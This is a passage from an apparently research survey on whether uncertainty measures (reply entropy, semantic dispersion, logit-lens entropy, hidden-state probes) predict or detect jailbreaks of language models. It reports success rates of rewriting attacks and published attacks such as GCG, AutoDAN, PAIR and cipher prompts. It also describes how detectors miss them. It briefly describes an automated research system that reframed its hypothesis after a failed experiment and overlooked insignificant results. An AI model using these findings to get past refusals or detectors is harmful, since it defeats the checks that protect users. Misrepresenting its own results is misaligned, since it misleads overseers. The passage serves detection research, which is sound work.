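Low success rates also make it hard to estimate the entropy of the model's decision to refuse or answer. In theory, this entropy could be used to rank these requests by vulnerability, but with only a handful of replies to each, most requests would get only refusals and have an estimated entropy of 0.

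Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, tested how many replies an evaluator needs. They sampled up to five replies per request from four small models and found that using a single reply underestimated vulnerability. Most of the increase in measured vulnerability came by about the third reply, so they recommend roughly three as a compromise between coverage and the amount of sampling.

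Requests that are still refused at the plateau may not be safe. If every request had a compliance probability of 0.05, the share with at least one success would keep rising, from 5% with one reply to 14% with three and 23% with five. An early plateau suggests a mixture in which some requests succeed quickly and the rest have very low probabilities. Three replies may be enough to find the first group, but they are too few to show how low the probabilities in the second group are.

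### Rewriting harmful requests at five levels

Wu and colleagues measured uncertainty and attack success together. They compared original harmful requests with four increasingly strong rewritings, from small changes in wording to an academic framing. For each version, they sampled eight replies of up to 128 tokens at temperature 0.8 and counted the attack as successful if a judge found at least one reply unsafe. The results for AdvBench requests were as follows.

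| Model | Rewriting | Success | Token-level entropy | Semantic dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.01 | 0.345 | 0.088 |
| | Minor | 0.00 | 0.348 | 0.091 |
| | Moderate | 0.01 | 0.387 | 0.099 |
| | High | 0.19 | 0.404 | 0.141 |
| | Strongest | 0.42 | 0.435 | 0.147 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.02 | 0.539 | 0.359 |
| | Minor | 0.04 | 0.547 | 0.363 |
| | Moderate | 0.26 | 0.549 | 0.267 |
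| | High | 0.26 | 0.559 | 0.296 |
| | Strongest | 0.90 | 0.650 | 0.153 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.02 | 0.235 | 0.094 |
| | Minor | 0.04 | 0.236 | 0.094 |
| | Moderate | 0.11 | 0.238 | 0.091 |
| | High | 0.56 | 0.320 | 0.150 |
| | Strongest | 0.77 | 0.334 | 0.114 |

Token-level entropy rose with the strength of the rewriting on all three models, and success broadly rose too, but the two did not always change at the same point. On Llama 2, almost half of the total increase in entropy had occurred by the moderate level, where success was still 0.01. On Llama 3.2, success jumped from 0.04 to 0.26 between the minor and moderate levels while entropy barely changed.

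The choice of requests also matters. Llama 2 had an entropy of 0.435 on the strongest AdvBench rewritings, and the success rate was 0.42. On the strongest rewritings from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, the entropy was slightly lower at 0.428, but the success rate was 0.72.

An entropy threshold set on one model would fail badly on another. Plain requests on Llama 3.2 almost never succeeded, yet their entropy of 0.539 was higher than the 0.435 for the most successful rewritings on Llama 2. On Qwen3, the strongest rewritings succeeded 77% of the time with an entropy of 0.334, which is lower than that of plain requests on Llama 2.

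These figures are all averages over many requests, so they don't show whether entropy predicts which individual prompts succeed. Within the strongest level, for example, successful and failed requests could have had the same entropy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no calibrated way to sort individual prompts into stable and unstable ones. Rewriting the prompts also changed their length and vocabulary, either of which might raise entropy without affecting the model's decision.

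The decision to refuse or answer can account for very little of the rise in token-level entropy. That decision has at most 1 bit of entropy, which would add less than 0.01 to the average per token over a 128-token reply, whereas the average on Llama 2 rose by 0.090. Most of the increase must have come from other choices, such as how to phrase an answer or what to include in it. This may explain why token-level entropy kept rising at high success rates, where the entropy of the decision should eventually fall.

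The same pattern held for existing attacks. Averaged over Llama 2 and Qwen3, entropy rose from 0.289 for the original requests to between 0.306 and 0.378 for four published attacks. The attack with the highest entropy, a conversation over several turns, also had the highest success rate, at 0.81. However, PAIR had slightly higher entropy than AmpleGCG, which appends generated text, but succeeded less often (0.18 against 0.24). A comparison of four attacks is suggestive at best, and a long conversation differs from a plain request in many ways besides its chance of success.

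### Does semantic dispersion capture the turning point?

Semantic dispersion, the average distance in meaning between the eight replies, should track the model's decision more closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that it peaks when a model is undecided and falls again when the model complies consistently. Qwen3 fits this description, with a peak at the second-strongest level, and so does Llama 2 on HarmBench. But on AdvBench, Llama 2's dispersion kept rising through the strongest level.

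Llama 3.2 fits the pattern least well, although its dispersion fell from 0.359 to 0.153 as the success rate rose to 0.90. Its dispersion was highest, at 0.363, at the minor level, where 96% of requests had received eight safe replies. Most of that dispersion must therefore come from differences among safe replies rather than uncertainty about whether to comply.

Changing the temperature confirms that dispersion can change almost independently of success. When Wu and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2, dispersion for the plain requests on Llama 3.2 fell from 0.359 to 0.118, while success fell only from 0.02 to 0.01. For the strongest rewritings, dispersion roughly halved while success stayed at about 0.9.

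The success measure also makes it hard to locate the supposed turning point. An attack can succeed on 90% of requests within eight tries even when far fewer than 90% of replies comply. If every request had the same probability of compliance, a probability of only 0.25 would be enough. The entropy of the decision to comply or refuse would then be 0.81 bits and would keep rising until the probability reached 0.5, so the fall in dispersion would not mean that the model was becoming consistent again.

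An intermediate success rate likewise doesn't prove that the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses the same request. The rate of 0.42 on Llama 2 could mean that the model always answered 42% of requests and never answered the rest, in which case the decision entropy would be 0 for each request. It could also mean that every request had a compliance probability of about 0.07. Wu and colleagues could distinguish these cases by reporting how many of the eight replies to each request were unsafe. Larsen's repeated labels show that some plain requests have intermediate probabilities, but not how common these are for the rewritten requests.

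### Weaker refusal signals inside the model

Wu and colleagues also looked for signs of refusal in the network's internal activity. One measure uses the refusal direction, which researchers find by subtracting the average internal state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. A high score means the model's internal state resembles its states for recognisably harmful prompts. On Llama 2 the score fell from 0.677 for plain requests to 0.083 for the strongest rewritings, and on Llama 3.2 it fell from 0.273 to 0.035. A second measure, based on how closely internal states match refusal-related vocabulary, fell on all three models.

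Higher output entropy combined with a weaker refusal signal may not reliably indicate a jailbreak. Harmless prompts also have a weak refusal signal, because of how researchers construct the refusal direction, and an open-ended harmless question can have high entropy. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the combination separates successful attacks from such questions.

They tested whether the refusal signal affects behavior by suppressing it in the last four layers of Llama 2. For plain requests, the score fell from 0.565 to 0.193 and success rose from 0.01 to 0.04. At the strongest level of rewriting, success stayed at 0.42. The signal therefore seems to play some part in refusal, but suppressing it raised success much less than rewriting the requests did. Semantic dispersion changed by about 0.002 or less at every level, even where success increased.

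Biroli found another internal sign of vulnerability in the network's state at the end of the prompt. A linear predictor using only that state explained 69% of the variation in log success rates between noisy versions of the same request, on held-out data. Information about the chance of compliance can thus be present before the model writes a reply, even when the reply's entropy is a poor guide to it.

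### Semantic entropy as a jailbreak detector

The most direct test of semantic entropy for this purpose gave a negative result. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes how an automated research system ran the test and wrote it up as a paper, *The Consistency Confound* (2025). The test was based on the idea that competing objectives should make a model's sampled replies disagree. The system grouped the replies with an encoder and tested Llama and Qwen models on two sets of harmful requests.

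Semantic entropy missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts and did worse than simpler measures of how much the replies varied. The results were also very sensitive to the settings. In 73% to 97% of the misses, the model gave consistent, formulaic refusals, so the replies formed few groups and the entropy was low.

Semantic entropy is low for a harmful prompt that the model always refuses. That low score is a miss if the aim is to flag every harmful prompt, but it is correct if the aim is to predict successful jailbreaks. Most of the reported misses are of this kind, so they are not evidence that semantic entropy fails to predict jailbreak success.

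The way the project reached its result is also a reason for caution. The system first tried to show that the detector worked, then changed the hypothesis after the first experiment to explain why it failed. People had to step in when the system overlooked degenerate outputs and statistically insignificant results. The low entropy of stock refusals agrees with what Shen and colleagues found, so the proposed explanation is more credible than the exact miss rates.

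A related method, *NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois and colleagues, 2025), gave more encouraging results. It compares replies using a score that is sensitive to negation, which should help to separate "I can help" from "I cannot help", and flags replies that deviate from expected safe behavior. This gives it an advantage over semantic entropy, because consistently harmful answers can still look abnormal. It also means that the method's success would not show that uncertainty identifies jailbreaks.

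Luo and Gowda tested a simplified version and found that it caught more successful jailbreaks than a detector based on word frequencies, but with many more false positives. Safe replies to the same request often differed from each other too. The evidence is thin because they found only 16 successful outputs on the weakly aligned DistilGPT2 and 4 on Gemma, and they used simple automated rules to identify them. With four successes, each one accounts for a quarter of the AUROC, so a single mistaken label could make a useful detector look useless.

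## Entropy inside the network while it reads the prompt

The uncertainty measures discussed so far use the model's reply, or at least its probabilities for the first token. But a model also computes next-token probabilities at every position of the prompt, and researchers can estimate them partway through the network, before the model replies. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues found that the way the entropy of these probabilities changes from the start of a prompt to its end separated harmful requests from everyday ones very well on two of three models. The separation vanished when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, and it reversed for one set of harmful requests.

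### The logit lens

For each token it reads, a language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers called a hidden state. Every layer adds an update to this list. After the last layer, the model rescales the list (normalisation) and multiplies it by its output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the program converts these scores into probabilities.

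The logit lens skips the remaining layers. A researcher takes the hidden state h at a middle layer, applies the output matrix W straight away and reads a next-token distribution:

p = softmax(W · norm(h)),

where softmax is that conversion at temperature 1. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe this as setting all the later updates to zero. The researcher then computes the entropy of p at each position of the prompt. One pass over the prompt is enough, and the model doesn't have to generate any replies.

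These entropies measure the model's uncertainty about the words of the prompt. At "thanks" in "So long and thanks for", the lens shows how uncertain the model is about the next word, even though the user has already written "for". Only the last position of a prompt predicts the first token of the reply, and the sequence that Nikolenko and colleagues define stops one position earlier. Their measure therefore does not directly estimate whether the model will refuse.

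The lens can also misrepresent what a layer has computed. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of two older models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens's average token probabilities differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Their "tuned lens" adds a small trained correction for each layer. They used it to detect prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input) from how predictions changed across layers, often with near-perfect accuracy.

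Nikolenko and colleagues used the uncorrected lens and list the distortion as a limitation. Their printed formula also omits the normalisation that *TriLens* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements, describes as part of the standard method. If their code omits it too, the size of the hidden state affects the entropy. Halving every number in h would halve every logit, just as doubling the temperature would. A trend in entropy could then be partly a trend in the size of the hidden states.

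### Level and trend features

A level feature, such as the mean or maximum, summarises how high the entropy is over the whole prompt. A trend feature summarises how the entropy changes from one position to the next. The three invented prompts below have the same five entropy values in different orders.

| Prompt | Entropy by position | Mean | Maximum | Kendall's tau | Monotonicity (falling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
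| A | 6, 5, 3, 4, 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.8 | 0.75 |
| B | 3, 5, 2, 6, 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| C | 4, 3, 2, 6, 5 | 4 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

Kendall's tau is the share of all pairs of positions in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. Five positions make ten pairs, and in prompt A the value rises only between positions 3 and 4, so tau is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8. Monotonicity is the share of steps between neighbouring positions that go in a chosen direction. In A, three of the four steps go down.

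The level features don't distinguish the three prompts. The two trend features can conflict, as in prompt C, where entropy falls in two short runs with a jump between them. Most steps go down, but the later values tend to be higher. A prompt of several sentences might show this pattern if each sentence becomes more predictable as it goes on and entropy jumps at the start of the next.

### Harmful requests against everyday prompts

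Nikolenko and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B, measuring entropy at eight evenly spaced layers in each. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The harmless prompts in the main tests came from UltraChat, which contains mostly routine requests to an assistant, and from the harmless part of WildJailbreak. Pairing each harmful set with each harmless set gave six comparisons, each with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers used each feature directly as a score, without training a classifier. The table shows AUROCs at a layer about 69% of the way through each network.

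| Feature | Prompts | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Average of six pairings | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's tau | Average of six pairings | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Monotonicity | UltraChat and AdvBench | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |
| Kendall's tau | UltraChat and AdvBench | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| Mean entropy | UltraChat and AdvBench | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.617 |

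Entropy showed a stronger downward trend for harmful requests on Llama and Qwen, but an upward trend on Gemma. The researchers estimated the direction for each model on separate data and then kept it fixed, so the method needs some labelled harmful prompts even though it involves no training. Applying Llama's direction to Gemma would give an AUROC of about 0.20 with Kendall's tau, instead of 0.80.

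The averages also include some weak results. On Qwen, Kendall's tau was barely better than guessing at separating StrongREJECT from UltraChat (0.541), while monotonicity separated AdvBench from WildJailbreak perfectly.

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the useful information is in the trend rather than the level, and is strongest in the middle of the network. Their appendix supports this only in part. At the last of the eight layers, mean entropy had an average AUROC of 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen, nearly as high as monotonicity's best. On Llama, it beat monotonicity at that layer (0.865). The appendix seems to score each feature in whichever direction works better, since none of its values is below 0.5. This inflates the scores of weak features but matters little for values above 0.9.

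Mean entropy at the last layer gave a strong result, so the missing comparison with a perplexity filter is important. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to the model, based on the probabilities of the words the user actually wrote. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the logarithm of perplexity should be close to the mean entropy of the model's final predictions. A perplexity filter might therefore have done about as well without the logit lens.

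Some of the separation also appears very early in the network. The maximum entropy at the first layer had an average AUROC of 0.930 on Llama and 0.819 on Qwen, before the model had done much to combine the words into a meaning. Vocabulary could plausibly explain this, as could prompt length, because a maximum can only stay the same or rise as a prompt gets longer. Monotonicity on Llama had reached 0.931 by layer 4 of 32. The drop at the end of the network also differs between models. Between the 69% layer and the last one, Kendall's tau fell from 0.796 to 0.458 on Gemma, but only from 0.752 to 0.743 on Qwen.

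### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

When the researchers took their harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, the AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma, averaged over the three harmful sets. The harmless requests in this benchmark are close in topic and style to harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the harmless and harmful prompts, and conclude that the signal follows a prompt's structure, not its harmfulness.

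Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because overlap alone would lower the AUROC only to 0.5. On Llama, the AUROC was 0.420 for HarmBench and 0.090 for StrongREJECT, and the average implies about 0.53 for AdvBench. When a StrongREJECT request was paired with a harmless prompt, the harmless prompt scored as more harmful in 91% of pairs.

Together with the main results, these figures put the prompt sets in a rough order on Llama. JailbreakBench's harmless prompts and AdvBench's harmful ones have the strongest falling trend, followed by HarmBench, StrongREJECT, UltraChat and WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Harmless prompts appear at both ends, so harmfulness can't determine the order.

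The form of the request might explain a falling trend. Nikolenko and colleagues print four of the JailbreakBench prompts, each a single short instruction such as "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste." An instruction like this leaves fewer plausible continuations as it goes on, whether or not it is harmful, while a longer prompt keeps starting new sentences. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the trend on Gemma rises. Many people would also dispute the harmless label on another of the four, which asks for an email that prompts a user for their login credentials. Doubtful labels like this could pull the AUROC down towards 0.5, but they couldn't pull it as low as 0.09.

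Other work also suggests that entropy inside a network depends heavily on the type of task. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to the tokens that models generate and recorded how entropy changed from layer to layer. A simple classifier used these profiles to distinguish whether a model was continuing a children's story, counting its words or identifying its subject or moral, with an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.98 on six models. None of the tasks was harmful. The shape of the profile also differed between model families, which makes it less surprising that Gemma's trend is in the opposite direction. However, these profiles track entropy across layers, not across positions in the prompt.

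Nikolenko and colleagues say the control shows what the signal measures, and they don't consider it a failure because most harmless prompts in ordinary use are routine requests. They therefore say the score is relative to a chosen set of harmless prompts and is not an absolute detector of harmful content.

### Plain requests and base models

The study has "jailbreaks" in its title, but its harmful prompts are mostly plain harmful requests. The AUROC of 0.941 therefore shows that the trend separates such requests from everyday prompts, but not that it can be used to detect the same requests inside a jailbreak. The researchers also didn't check whether any prompt obtained a harmful reply, and they state that jailbreak success is outside the study's scope.

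The WildJailbreak results could be misleading about real attacks. WildJailbreak includes harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak-style wording as well as plain ones. If the sample contained many of these wrapped prompts, the near-perfect AUROC would mean that wrapped prompts tend to look harmless and plain requests harmful. An attacker could then lower a harmful request's score just by wrapping it.

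The researchers leave comparisons with perplexity, prompt length, vocabulary and topic for future work, along with tests that record whether safety-trained models refuse. The refusal tests are still needed because, judging by their download names, two of the three models had only pretraining. Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-7b are the names of base models, while Qwen3-8B is the name of a chat model. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) also lists LLaMA-3.1-8B as a base model and uses a separate version, with "Instruct" in its name, as the one with further training.

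If the names are accurate, two of the three models had no safety training, so a conflict between refusing and complying can't explain the trend in them. Base Llama and the chat version of Qwen had the same average AUROC, which suggests that the trend doesn't depend on safety training, although a proper test would compare the base and chat versions of one model. Kadali and Papalexakis didn't measure uncertainty, but they could use patterns in hidden states to separate jailbreak prompts from harmless ones in base models, chat models and a model with its safety training removed. Such patterns can show that a prompt is unusual without showing that the model is vulnerable to it.

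### Estimating semantic entropy before the reply

Sampling enough replies to compute semantic entropy is too slow for checking every request. In *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) sample replies in advance, only for the training prompts, and compute a version of semantic entropy for each prompt that takes safety into account. They then train a probe, a small network that reads the language model's hidden states, to estimate this score. The probe needs a single pass over a new prompt and gives its estimate before the model generates a token.

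The researchers tested the method on the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B with 9,697 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts. The best probe, which combined several layers, had an AUROC of 0.989 and an accuracy of 96.7%. Labelling every prompt harmful would have been 58% accurate on the full set. The method used about a hundredth of the computation of defences that sample several replies.

This result is much better than the automated project described earlier achieved with ordinary semantic entropy. The safety weighting may account for much of the difference, because a safety-weighted score can separate a consistent refusal from a consistent answer to a harmless question, though both have low semantic entropy. The high AUROC is therefore not evidence that uncertainty in particular identifies harmful prompts. Comparing a probe trained on unweighted entropy with the same probe trained on safety labels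 alone would test whether it does.

### Does entropy add anything to the hidden state?

Many probes read hidden states without measuring uncertainty. The entropy at a position is a fixed function of the hidden state there, so it can't contain information that the hidden state lacks. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible probe should do at least as well using hidden states alone. Entropy could still be useful in practice, because a simple linear probe can't compute it, and a probe that reads one number is less prone to overfitting than one that reads thousands. Nikolenko and colleagues leave the comparison with hidden-state probes to future work.

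Work on probes suggests that the order of positions may matter more than the entropy. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the last token's hidden state alone, using plain harmful and harmless prompts. He tested them on harmful requests with and without jailbreak templates, and on harmless XSTest questions that look dangerous. He also fitted two statistical models of how the hidden state changes from token to token, one to harmful training prompts and one to harmless ones, and classified each new prompt by which model fitted it better. The table shows the share of prompts flagged.

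| Model | Last token, plain harmful | Last token, wrapped harmful | Last token, harmless | Trajectory, wrapped harmful | Trajectory, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The trajectory method caught more jailbreaks with fewer false alarms, without using entropy. In every missed jailbreak where Doda could locate the original request in the prompt, the last-token probe scored high at the request but low by the end. Taking the highest score at any position didn't solve the problem, because it flagged every harmless question as well as every jailbreak. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) describe a similar weakness in probes that monitor text as it streams, where a few sensitive words in a harmless context can set off an alarm. A maximum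 ignores the order of the positions, as level features do. The advantage of trend features over mean entropy in the middle layers may therefore come from keeping that order. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* also reports better jailbreak detection using hidden states from several layers and positions, without entropy.

Probes that don't use uncertainty can have the same weakness as the entropy trend, so switching from entropy to hidden states doesn't by itself produce a detector of harmfulness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that such probes mostly learn typical instruction patterns and trigger words. In one test, accuracy fell from 100% on AdvBench prompts to 27.5% on versions that controlled for these patterns.

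A detector of harmfulness may also be a poor guide to which attacks succeed. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, put jailbreak wrappers around 100 harmful requests to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and obtained 27 harmful replies. An internal score trained to recognise harmful intent separated the wrapped harmful prompts from wrapped harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.803. Its AUROC for separating successful attacks from failed ones was only 0.220, which means that successful attacks tended to score as less harmful than failed ones. This may be because a wrapper that hides harmful intent well from the score also hides it from the processes that lead the model to refuse, but the researchers say their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

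The hidden states did contain information about success. When Luo and colleagues trained a probe on the same internal features but used the outcomes as labels, its AUROC rose to 0.930. It was still 0.875 on types of wrapper left out of the training, but only 0.725 on prompts from WildJailbreak. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues studied 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods. Their probes predicted success with over 80% accuracy on three of five chat models when the training data included the same methods, but accuracy was often below chance on methods the probes had not seen. An entropy feature would add something useful if it improved predictions for unseen attacks, where these probes often fail.

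## Prompt length, rare wording and other confounds

A confound here is a factor that affects both a model's uncertainty and an attack's chance of success. Jailbreak prompts differ from plain requests in length, vocabulary and other ways, so successful attacks could coincide with higher entropy even if uncertainty doesn't contribute to their success. Researchers have often measured how these factors affect success, but rarely how they affect uncertainty.

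### Confounds and steps on the causal path

Rare wording could explain a correlation between uncertainty and jailbreak success in two ways. It might make the model uncertain and, separately, take the request outside the range of the safety training. Rare wording would then be a confound, because it raises both uncertainty and the chance of success, while uncertainty itself has no effect on whether the model complies. Alternatively, rare wording might make the model uncertain, and that uncertainty might make it comply. In that case, uncertainty would be part of how rare wording causes the jailbreak.

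To see how to tell these cases apart, suppose a researcher has 100 attacks in common wording and 100 in rare wording, and the model is uncertain about 20 of the first set and 80 of the second.

| | Wording is a confound | Uncertainty is a step on the path |
|---|---|---|
| What decides success | 10% for common wording, 50% for rare | 10% if certain, 50% if uncertain |
| Success, all certain prompts | 18% | 10% |
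| Success, all uncertain prompts | 42% | 50% |
| Success, rare and certain | 50% | 10% |
| Success, rare and uncertain | 50% | 50% |

Rare wording may raise a model's uncertainty and the jailbreak success rate separately, or it may raise uncertainty, which in turn makes jailbreaks more likely to succeed. In both cases, prompts that produce high uncertainty succeed more often. If the researcher compares only prompts with equally rare wording, this difference disappears in the first case and remains in the second.

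Controlling for rare wording fails if wording determines uncertainty almost completely. If the model were certain about every common prompt and uncertain about every rare one, equally rare prompts would never differ in uncertainty, so controlling for rarity would remove the effect the researcher is looking for. A noisy measure of uncertainty causes a similar problem. If rarity tracks the model's real uncertainty better than measured entropy does, entropy will seem to add little once the researcher controls for rarity.

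A more direct test would change the uncertainty without changing the prompt. Shen and colleagues came close to this by rewarding models for high-entropy replies. Attack success rose, but the training also changed what the models tended to say.

### Prompt length

A longer prompt could raise or lower a model's uncertainty. More context usually makes the next words easier to predict, but a very long prompt may also be unlike the training data. Prompt length can also change the length of the reply, which affects many uncertainty scores. Vashurin and colleagues note that in translation, input length largely determines output length. No published experiment seems to have measured reply entropy while varying only prompt length.

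There is more evidence about jailbreak success, but much of it is weak. In *Guardians of the Agentic System*, Barua, Rahman and colleagues (2025) plot success against the number of characters in a jailbreak prompt, and the line rises for every model. They don't hold the type of attack or the request constant, so the longer prompts may have come from better attacks. They also list an "entropy" for each model's prompts, but this measures how varied the prompts' wording was, not the model's uncertainty.

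*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.218 between the length in tokens of jailbreak prompts sent to ChatGPT and the harmfulness of the replies. The correlation is statistically significant, but length accounts for only about 5% of the variation in harmfulness.

Prompt length also varies with the attack family. In *JailbreakRadar* (2024), methods that start from a long human-written prompt produced prompts averaging more than 300 tokens, while methods that add a fixed number of tokens produced much shorter ones. *LatentBreak* (2025) reports that success rose with the length of an optimised prefix when the number of search steps stayed the same. A longer prefix gives the search more tokens to adjust, so the higher success may come from the search rather than from length itself.

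Safety training may even lead attackers to write longer prompts. Jailbreak prompts that people shared online averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as many as ordinary prompts, according to *Do Anything Now* (2023). Their length peaked in months when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT versions with stronger security. If attackers write longer prompts to get past stronger security, a dataset that mixes model versions could hide an effect of length or create a false one.

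Experiments that add filler text give better evidence about the effect of prompt length. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, put 50 harmful requests after contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. With instructions that encouraged compliance, the attacks' success rate rose at short lengths, then fell, and rose again near the models' maximum context length. The topic and harmfulness of the filler mattered much less than its length. A study that controls for length should therefore not assume that its effect is linear.

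The effect of length also differs between models. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models that could use tools on harmful multi-step tasks, with up to 200,000 tokens of padding added. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by about half according to the results section.

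Those refusal rates come from padding with random tokens, which makes the text rarer as well as longer. Coherent text lowered GPT-4.1-nano's performance less than random tokens of the same length did, so length can't be the only cause. Padding also made the models less capable. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so it could fail a harmful task because it had lost track of the task, even if it hadn't refused.

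A researcher can control for length by comparing successful and failed attacks of similar length within one attack family. Measuring the effect of length requires the same request at several lengths. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) provides suitable prompts for 100 harmful aims, each in four reasoning conditions and at three context lengths (0, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens). Measuring reply entropy on these 1,200 prompts would supply much of the missing evidence.

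### Reasoning length in D-REX

*D-REX* (Krishna, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested a related explanation, that an attack's success depends on the length of the model's written reasoning. The attacks hide malicious instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets a model's role before the user writes anything. An attack counts as successful if the model's reasoning follows those instructions while its reply looks harmless.

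Across seven models, jailbreaks succeeded more often against those with longer average reasoning. The researchers then sorted the attempts on each model by reasoning length, divided them into five equal groups and compared the success rates. They found no consistent trend within models, even when they used the same length limits for every model. They conclude that something else about the models, such as their capability, probably affects both reasoning length and vulnerability.

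This is a good test because it requires nothing extra and can overturn a striking result. A plot of average entropy against attack success for seven models would need the same check. But the test leaves some doubt, because each group still mixes different scenarios and attackers. The attack also affects reasoning length. A model that adopts a hidden plan may have more to write about, and controlling for reasoning length would then remove part of the attack's effect.

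### Rare wording and perplexity

The usual measure of rare wording is the perplexity of the prompt:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)),

where n is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Under mismatched generalization, rare wording could raise both uncertainty and success. Perplexity is also a natural baseline. If it detects attacks as well as the entropy of the reply does, entropy may be measuring little more than odd wording.

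Chen and colleagues used AUROC to compare how well high perplexity and low first-token confidence distinguish attacks from harmless prompts on Llama 2 7B.

| Attack | Perplexity | First-token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Hand-written, competing objectives | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Hand-written, mismatched generalization | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Cipher | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Rare wording could account for much of the apparent uncertainty on AutoDAN prompts. It poorly explains the results for hand-written attacks based on competing objectives, because confidence separates those attacks well from harmless prompts and perplexity barely does. However, that group pools several attacks, and some with unusually high perplexity could cancel out others with unusually low perplexity.

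Perplexity separates Cipher prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the Cipher prompts have the lower perplexity, so the AUROC for flagging high perplexity was between 0.01 and 0.03 across all six models. Chen and colleagues explain that the attack's fixed format and examples make its text more predictable than harmless prompts. A rule that flagged unusually low perplexity would have an AUROC of at least 0.97. A control for rare wording therefore has to account for both high and low perplexity, because a prompt can be unlike ordinary requests and still be easy to predict.

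Perplexity works best against attacks that append unreadable text. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) computes it over short stretches of each prompt so that a strange passage stands out. For one family of suffix attacks, the AUROC was 1.00 on three of four models and 0.73 on the fourth, Vicuna. Averaged over twelve attack families, it was only 0.52 to 0.60, because many of the other families use fluent text.

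Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorShield*, tested a perplexity filter against ten attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. It cut the success rate of GCG, a suffix attack, to zero on all three models but didn't change the success rates of the other nine attacks, including AutoDAN. This is compatible with an AUROC of around 0.8 for AutoDAN, because a threshold high enough to let ordinary prompts through may also let through every prompt that is only slightly unusual.

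Odd text can also hide an attack from a detector. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector based on hidden states on 850 harmful requests, with and without an unreadable suffix. On Llama 2 it caught 11% with the suffix and 94% without it, while on Mistral it caught nearly all of them either way. The detector doesn't measure uncertainty, but researchers could test an entropy score the same way. Removing the suffix may also stop the attack from working, so they should add a version with the suffix tokens in random order, which would still be odd but would probably have much less effect on refusals.

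### Low-resource languages

In languages with little training data, the wording is rare and the model understands it poorly. Poor understanding of Zulu, for example, may make a model both uncertain about a request and less likely to refuse it. Whether failing to refuse counts as a successful jailbreak depends on the judge, as Nguyen and colleagues found with translated requests.

The researchers also used a classifier trained on human preferences, which counted 62.7% of the translated requests as successes. With that classifier or the search for refusal phrases, high entropy on these prompts would appear to predict jailbreaks. But almost none succeeded according to the language model with written criteria, so the same entropy would mostly accompany failures. The best control is to translate harmless requests into the same languages. If their replies have equally high entropy, the uncertainty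 comes from the language rather than the harmful content.

### Topic and type of request

A request's topic can affect the model's uncertainty because some subjects allow more varied answers than others. It also affects whether a jailbreak succeeds, because safety training treats some subjects as more clearly harmful. *Don't Listen To Me* reports that requests about misinformation and malware were more likely to get detailed answers under all five jailbreak strategies it studied. An essay meant to mislead can also take many forms, so high entropy and high success might occur together just because a dataset contains many requests for misinformation.

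Whether a model refuses can depend more on the type of answer requested than on the topic. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) took refused requests for usable content and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The model answered 263 of the 265 rewritten requests every time. Matching prompts by topic alone would have missed this difference. A better control is to compare several wordings of the same harmful request, which holds the topic and the type of answer constant.

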